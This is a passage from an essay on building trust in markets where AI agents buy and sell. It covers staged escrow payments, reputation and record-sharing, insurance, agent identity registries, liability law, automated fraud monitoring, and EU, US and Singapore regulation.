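The shop's agent first finds out which person or company is responsible for the translating agent and asks the shopkeeper to approve the plan. It then orders a $100 sample, followed by seven stages of $700. For each stage, it puts the payment in escrow and releases it only after a human translator has reviewed a few randomly chosen pages. The translating agent has no access to the live shop, and nothing goes online until it has passed review.

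The shop never has more than $700 at risk at one time. If each review costs $40, all eight cost $320. Reviews that reliably catch bad work are worth that much if between about 13 and 96 per cent of unfamiliar agents are honest.

The shop can evaluate the work itself, because the stages also protect the translator. If the shop unfairly rejects a stage, the translator loses the $350 it spent on the work and can stop there. An independent evaluator is worth paying for only if the translator won't accept these terms.

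The sample tests skill better than honesty, since only a very impatient cheat would give up a $700 order to steal $100. The escrow and the reviews have to protect against deliberate cheating. The last stage needs the most careful review, because the translator has no later payment to lose.

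## Is outside intervention needed, and who should provide it?

When one shop pays to test the Finnish translator, the next shop can skip most of the testing. If the same developer built both shops' agents, this saving improves the developer's product, and if both shops hire through the same marketplace, the marketplace earns a second fee. The need for outside intervention depends on how much the developer and the marketplace already take into account the benefit to later buyers and the harm from cheats.

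### What developers and platforms already count

A buyer in the standing example that cannot check sellers refuses to deal when *p* is below 0.75, because it expects to lose 30(1 − *p*) − 10*p*. A developer that pools its agents' results can set this loss against later orders. If a seller that delivers once keeps delivering, each later order is worth 10*p* on average before the trial. The trial therefore pays for the developer's customers as a group if they expect to place more than

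3(1 − *p*)/*p* − 1

later orders with that seller.

| Honest share *p* | Average loss on the first deal | Later orders needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 26 |

This can work even for a developer with a small share of the market. If half of all sellers are honest and buyers will place 100 later orders with an honest seller, a developer with just over 2 per cent of the buyers has reason to pay for a trial. A developer that sets the default for millions of agents should try many unfamiliar sellers.

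However, if a trial with a new seller fails, the loss falls on the customer whose agent went first. A shopkeeper expects an agent to spend the shop's money for the shop, not on research for the developer's other customers, so the developer should refund failed trials or ask for consent. It should also try a new seller with one agent before the rest follow, because agents that share what they learn through a common default also share its mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent can make the same error in many firms at once, so the errors do not cancel out.

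A platform takes less account of its users' gains and losses than a developer does, because they affect it only through its fees. Suppose a marketplace keeps 1 from each order of 20, whether or not the seller delivers. Removing a cheat immediately costs the marketplace 1 per deal. It gains from the removal only if each victim would otherwise have taken more than one future order elsewhere. The victim's own loss of 30 doesn't affect this calculation. eBay had a reason to move better sellers up its search results because disappointed buyers left. A platform has much less reason to protect users who have no alternative.

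### Rival platforms and locked-in sellers

Competition lets users switch platforms, but it can also weaken a seller's fear of losing its reputation. Suppose the seller in the standing example divides its orders evenly among *n* platforms that do not share records, with β at 0.9. If it cheats on one platform, it loses only its later orders there, the first of which would have come *n* deals later. Honesty then pays only if βⁿ is at least 0.5. With six platforms the seller stays honest, but with seven it gains by cheating on each in turn.

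Sharing records would solve this, but a platform may profit from keeping them to itself. In the standing example, starting again without a record costs a seller about 11. An honest seller that cannot take its record to a rival platform faces a similar cost, so its current platform can charge up to about that much in extra fees before the seller leaves. Developers can have mixed motives too. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm selling agents to competing businesses might build agents that help keep prices high.

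*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical remedy called verifiable credentials, which are signed digital certificates. A marketplace signs a statement that a seller completed a job, the seller keeps the statement, and a later buyer checks the signature. The buyer still has to decide whether to trust the marketplace.

Credentials let an honest seller leave a platform with its record, but a cheat can leave too, because a seller that holds its own record can omit the bad parts. Platforms would therefore also need to share a list of proven thefts. They have less reason to resist sharing that list than sharing all their records, since they may have spent money to produce the good ones. For instance, a platform that subsidises a newcomer's first sale loses part of its return if a rival can use the result immediately.

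### What each instrument would repair

| Instrument | Failure it addresses | Cost to honest small sellers | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards or insurance for first trades | The first buyer takes the risk and later buyers benefit | Low, unless the insurer wants a deposit | The insurer sees the deal |
| Identity tied to an accountable person or firm | Cheats return under new names | A fixed cost, heaviest for those who sell little | High if anyone can look up the owner |
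| Liability for an agent's conduct | The operator profits while others bear the loss | Insurance premiums and legal risk | Operators keep detailed logs as evidence |
| Required disclosure | Buyers cannot see a change of model or owner | Paperwork after every change | May expose business secrets |
| Shared rating standards | Platforms' scores do not mean the same thing | Low | Ratings linked to payments reveal purchases |
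| Public registries | Platforms own the records, or nobody keeps them | A small fee, but an empty record looks bad | A lasting public trail of trades |

#### Insurance for first trades

If 70% of sellers are honest, fully insuring a blind deal costs 0.3 × 30 = 9 on average. An insured buyer expects to gain 7 from honest sellers and lose nothing to cheats, so it would pay up to 7 for the policy. A sponsor has to pay the remaining 2, which a developer or platform can do profitably if it expects more orders from the sellers that pass.

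Insurance can encourage fraud and carelessness, though. Two agents with the same owner could stage a failed deal and claim 30. An insured buyer also has no reason to choose carefully, and the calculations on copying showed that paying buyers to trust blindly makes sellers less honest in the long run. A sponsor should therefore pay only for trials whose results it can confirm and publish, and cover only part of the loss so that the buyer still prefers an honest seller. Rewarding sellers avoids some of these problems, but sellers could fake deliveries.

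#### Identity with someone behind it

Hadfield and Koh compare AI agents with people in early cities, where traders no longer knew everyone they dealt with. States responded by creating legal identities. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript people, and Athens registered its citizens, the only people who could own land or use the courts to enforce a contract. Firms today have to register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no such legal identity, and Hadfield and Koh think they will need one.

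One option is to register each agent to a person or firm that answers for everything it does. This addresses whitewashing, because a new wallet would no longer mean a new reputation. The fee would weigh most on sellers who earn little per deal. A registration that costs $50 a year takes five honest deals to earn back at a profit of $10 each, but 5,000 at a profit of one cent. Tomašev and colleagues mention that lawmakers could even make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. For payments of a few cents, that would do more harm than good. A rule that covered only payments above a certain value, or only sellers that handle large sums in total, would let a student's translation agent start without registering.

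Registration need not make owners' identities public. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A buyer agent could prove that it has enough money without disclosing its budget, which a seller might otherwise use to raise the price. Another kind of credential, proof of personhood, shows that a unique human is behind an account, based on that person's social connections or an iris scan.

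To protect privacy, the same paper recommends fresh proofs for each interaction, so that observers cannot link an agent's activities. But this would also leave sellers with no record, good or bad. The once-in-a-lifetime identifiers that Friedman and Resnick proposed are a better fit because they link a seller's conduct only within one market.

#### Liability, and who can pay

In the standing example, an able seller gains an extra $10 by cheating. If it has to repay the buyer's $30 whenever the buyer wins a claim, cheating stops being profitable once one in three cheated buyers wins. A fraudster that could never have done the work gains $20, so two in three have to win. But few buyers would sue over a loss of $30, and none would sue over five cents.

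The law also has to decide who pays when an agent causes harm. Hadfield and Koh note that courts rarely hold people liable for things they could not foresee or control, and that a principal is normally liable only for what its agent had actual or apparent authority to do. These rules work badly when the instruction is as broad as "make $1 million". The shopkeeper who gave it may have had no practical way to rule out a particular fraud, and the developer may not have known what the shopkeeper wanted.

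The alternative they discuss is legal personhood, modelled on the corporation. An agent could be sued in its own name and would need assets that a court could seize. Those assets would be a compulsory stake and, like any stake, would deter too little if they were too small. If the agent owns only 15, victims have to win two cases in three to deter even the able seller. An operator could also withdraw the agent's profits and let it go bankrupt.

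Tomašev and colleagues would treat a group of agents that cause harm together as one accountable body, as the law treats a company. That could suit agents that one firm deploys as a team. It fits an open market poorly, because agents that have just met have no shared money to pay damages and no manager who could have prevented the harm.

#### What records should contain

Required disclosure would mainly help buyers learn what sellers prefer to hide, such as a new owner or a replaced model. A regulator can enforce disclosure only against sellers it can identify, so a disclosure requirement depends on the identity rule.

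A public registry also needs rules for deleting old records. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke one contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist for ever. Deleting old records can help newcomers, because buyers otherwise tend to choose the few agents with long and favourable histories. But Hadfield and Koh also cite theoretical work by Pei in which agents can manipulate their records, and cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but can sometimes survive among players that last a moderate time. A registry could delete ordinary complaints within months but keep proven thefts on the owner's record for years.

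### Agent economies built on purpose

*Virtual Agent Economies* looks beyond repairing individual failures to agent economies as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues classify these economies by whether someone designed them and how easily trouble inside them can spread to the human economy. They expect a vast agent economy to emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading helped wipe about $1 trillion off share prices within minutes, before people could react.

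They want designers to build safeguards in advance, with layered oversight. Programs would watch trades as they happen and flag suspicious ones. A second layer of software could freeze an account or payment while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide only the hardest cases. Tamper-proof logs would let investigators trace what went wrong.

Agents trade so quickly that some automatic intervention is necessary, but automatic freezes would hit many honest sellers. Suppose one deal in 100 is fraudulent, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of frauds but also flags 5 per cent of honest deals. About 85 per cent of the frozen deals would then be honest. A week's delay in payment that a large firm can absorb may put a newcomer out of business. The monitor's operator should therefore have to review freezes quickly and compensate sellers for mistaken ones.

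Hadfield and Koh consider similar controls on which agents can enter a market. Governments might license agents for sensitive work such as law or finance, or allow them to trade only on approved platforms. Restricting agents to approved platforms means the market is no longer open, which may be right for managing a power grid but is hard to justify for buying photographs.

Both papers mainly propose research and design work, and neither tests its proposals. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as one managing a university campus's energy use. This would show whether the monitoring works among known participants, but less about whether it works among strangers, since nobody can easily leave a campus project and return under a new name.

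### The case for leaving it to competition

History gives some support for leaving agent markets alone. Hadfield and Koh note that long before modern regulators existed, merchants kept records of one another's conduct and formed exclusive clubs, which contributed a good deal to Europe's commercial revolution. They also concede that governments do not yet know whether or how to regulate advanced AI. A rule written now could lock in a poor design.

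The market is also still so small that an expensive public system could easily cost more than the fraud it prevented. Fixed compliance costs would favour the largest firms, which are the most able to lock sellers in.

Private standards have solved related problems before. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys. In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), he argues that online shopping grew only after browsers and websites adopted a shared encryption standard, shown to users as a padlock. No single retailer could have created that standard. He wants governments to help set standards for agents, but expects industry to do most of the technical work.

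His own example of payment cards shows the limits of this approach. American banks and shops went on using magnetic stripes, which fraudsters could copy, for years after other countries had moved to chips. Each side would have had to pay for new equipment while others received part of the benefit. In 2015 the card networks ended the delay by making whichever side had not upgraded bear certain fraud losses. They could impose this rule without a new law, but only because nearly every bank and shop depended on them. An open market for agents has no such body. A facilitator that tried to impose refunds on x402 sellers could lose those sellers to a facilitator that did not.

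Competition handles some failures much better than others. Developers have a reason to pool results and pay for trials because customers benefit directly, but platforms have little reason to help rivals identify cheats or to make it easier for good sellers to leave.

### Do rules displace trust?

Another objection is that rules can make people less trustworthy. If a law guarantees decent treatment, a seller gains less from being known as honest.

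*Public Trust, The Law, and Financial Investment* (Carlin, Dorobantu and Viswanathan, 2008) models this with brokers who invest clients' money twice. At the start, each broker decides whether to pay a private cost to become trustworthy. This cost is lower for brokers with strong social ties. Clients cannot see the choice, but everyone sees whether the first investment succeeds. A trustworthy broker succeeds more often, so clients pay a broker more for the second investment if the first one succeeded.

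The law sets a minimum level of service that even selfish brokers must provide. If a trustworthy broker succeeds half the time and the legal minimum is 10 per cent of that, a selfish one succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Raising the minimum protects clients, but it also makes success weaker evidence of trustworthiness, so brokers have less to gain from succeeding.

In one of the paper's examples, brokers' costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a trustworthy broker has an even chance of earning the client a return of 1. The model's formula then gives these results:

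| Legal minimum | Trustworthy brokers | What clients will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 22% | 0.11 |
| 16% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 22% | 0% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.25 |

A weak law is worse than no law here, because it removes the reason to be trustworthy without giving clients enough protection to make up for it. A strong law is better than either if it does not cost too much to enforce.

Carlin and colleagues also find cases where law and trust support each other. When becoming trustworthy is expensive for most brokers, the market can settle at a low level of trust that rises as the law gets stricter. But this balance is unstable. If slightly more brokers are trustworthy, success becomes better evidence of trustworthiness, and still more brokers find honesty worthwhile. If slightly fewer are, the share of honest brokers keeps falling. When brokers copy whatever is most profitable, the balance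 is therefore a tipping point, and a stricter law raises the share of trustworthy brokers needed to get past it. This makes the result weak support for regulating agent markets.

The paper's more useful conclusion is that leaving a market unregulated can be best only if the potential gains from investment are high and social ties let people be trustworthy without giving up much. A well-known developer might meet the condition on social ties because, unlike the anonymous owner of a new wallet, it has a reputation to protect.

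#### When enforcement helps cheats take part

*Trust, Introspection, and Market Participation* (Adriani and Sonderegger, 2009) describes a different way for rules to displace honesty. In the model, people estimate how honest strangers are partly from their own honesty. Honest people therefore expect more honesty, trade more and gain from deals that dishonest people are too suspicious to try. These gains can outweigh what honest people lose by never cheating, so honesty can spread. If enforcement makes trading safer, dishonest people start to trade as well, and honest people lose their advantage.

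With the payoffs from the paper's main example, the results depend on the share of cheating attempts that enforcement prevents:

| Attempts prevented | What happens over time |
|---|---|
| None | Honesty takes over if at least about 91% of people start honest |
| 20% | Honesty takes over if at least about 80% start honest |
| 30% | Honesty takes over if at least about 71% start honest |
| 50% | Honesty dies out from any mixed start, and trade stops |
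| 70% | Honesty dies out, but enforcement alone makes trade worthwhile |

A little enforcement helps honesty spread, and a large amount makes honesty unnecessary. A moderate amount destroys honesty, so the middle of the range is the dangerous part, as in the model of brokers.

This mechanism probably applies less to software. Adriani and Sonderegger say it works only if a person cannot combine a cheat's conduct with an honest person's optimism, and a developer can easily build an agent that has both. The first mechanism carries over more easily. If escrow refunds every buyer whose file fails to arrive, buyers learn little about a seller from a record of files delivered, and developers have less reason to earn one. Where possible, rules for agent markets should therefore cover a whole problem rather than part of it. An escrow that checks only whether a translation arrived could weaken sellers'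 reasons to be reliable without protecting buyers from bad Finnish translations.

#### Evidence from 74 countries

*A Blessing and a Curse?* (Robbins, 2012) looked for these effects in surveys from 74 countries between 1980 and 2009. Its most useful analysis compares each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent features such as climate or legal tradition.

The share of people who trusted strangers rose by about 1.5 percentage points for each one-point fall in market regulation on a ten-point scale. This fits the idea that rules displace trust, but the result loses statistical significance if the analysis includes four countries that Robbins treated as outliers or leaves out the Nordic countries. Stronger workers' rights, also a form of regulation, were associated with more trust.

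Robbins concludes that trust rises steadily with the protection of property rights, but the main estimates imply that trust falls as protection improves up to about 6.8 on a ten-point scale and rises only after that. The average country scored 6.5. This pattern resembles the two models, in which partial measures do the most harm. But it depends on the Nordic countries, and survey answers about strangers may measure honesty as much as trust. The study gives no good reason to avoid rules in general, and it cannot show what a registry for software would do.

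### Law and standards in late 2026

#### The European Union

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a law against manipulative selling. It would replace 27 national versions of the present rules on unfair commercial practices with one regulation. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) includes AI agents that act on people's behalf among the problems the law tackles. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists agents among the areas where it is not yet clear how well the law would protect consumers. The Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

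Even if it passes, the act will cover only businesses' dealings with consumers. It could help a person whose shopping agent falls for a manipulative offer, but not a shop whose agent buys stolen photographs from another firm's agent. Much of the trade among agents is between businesses.

A new EU directive on defective products applies to agents, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for lost money. The directive therefore won't cover the typical loss in an agent market, which is financial. The European Commission had also proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it. Recent incidents with agents have renewed calls for such a law, and Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) discusses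 the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

A liability law might not leave buyers much better off, since sellers in Erlei and Meub's simulated market raised their prices in response to one.

#### The United States and Singapore

American law has long accepted contracts made by software. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" took part, as long as the law can attribute the agent's action to the person it would bind. Consumer protection seems to be moving in a similar direction. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, interprets recent remarks by the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, as meaning that whoever instructs an agent is liable for what it does. This is a training firm's interpretation of a speech, not a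 binding rule. The principle would clearly cover an operator that told its agent to defraud people, but it is less helpful when a harmless instruction leads to fraud that nobody asked for.

Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act likewise upholds contracts that automated systems make with each other without human review. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), one firm's trading program sold at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, and the exchange cancelled the trades. Singapore's highest court ruled against the exchange. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew and intended. They could do this because the program followed fixed rules that one person had written. With a language model, no programmer chose the particular offer, so the same question may have no clear answer.

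#### Payment authorisation

Payment firms have moved faster than lawmakers, but on a narrower problem. Shikiar says agent payments require proof of what the agent is and who deployed it, limits set by the person it acts for, and a way for that person to withdraw permission at any time. He names Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as contributions already in use.

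These standards mostly protect shops and banks from agents that lack permission to buy. They also protect a buyer whose agent is hijacked, because the thief cannot spend beyond the limit. But an authorised payment can still go to a cheat, and withdrawing permission afterwards does not recover money that has settled on a blockchain. The industry would need to put the same effort into verifying sellers, so that a buyer's agent could confirm which person or firm would be responsible for a failed delivery.

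#### What is left for governments

Developers can pay for trials, and payment firms can verify permissions, because both profit from doing so. Public authorities have better reason to act where no firm would profit. They could require large platforms to let sellers take their records to other platforms and to share reports of proven thefts. They could also require an accountable owner only for sellers that handle more than a set amount of money.

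Outside intervention is needed most where each victim loses too little to complain. A seller agent that takes five cents from each of a million buyers makes $50,000, and no buyer will spend a dollar to recover five cents. A platform might notice the pattern, but it earned fees on those sales and may be reluctant to act. A consumer authority with access to the payment records could bring one case for all the buyers if it could identify the agent's owner.
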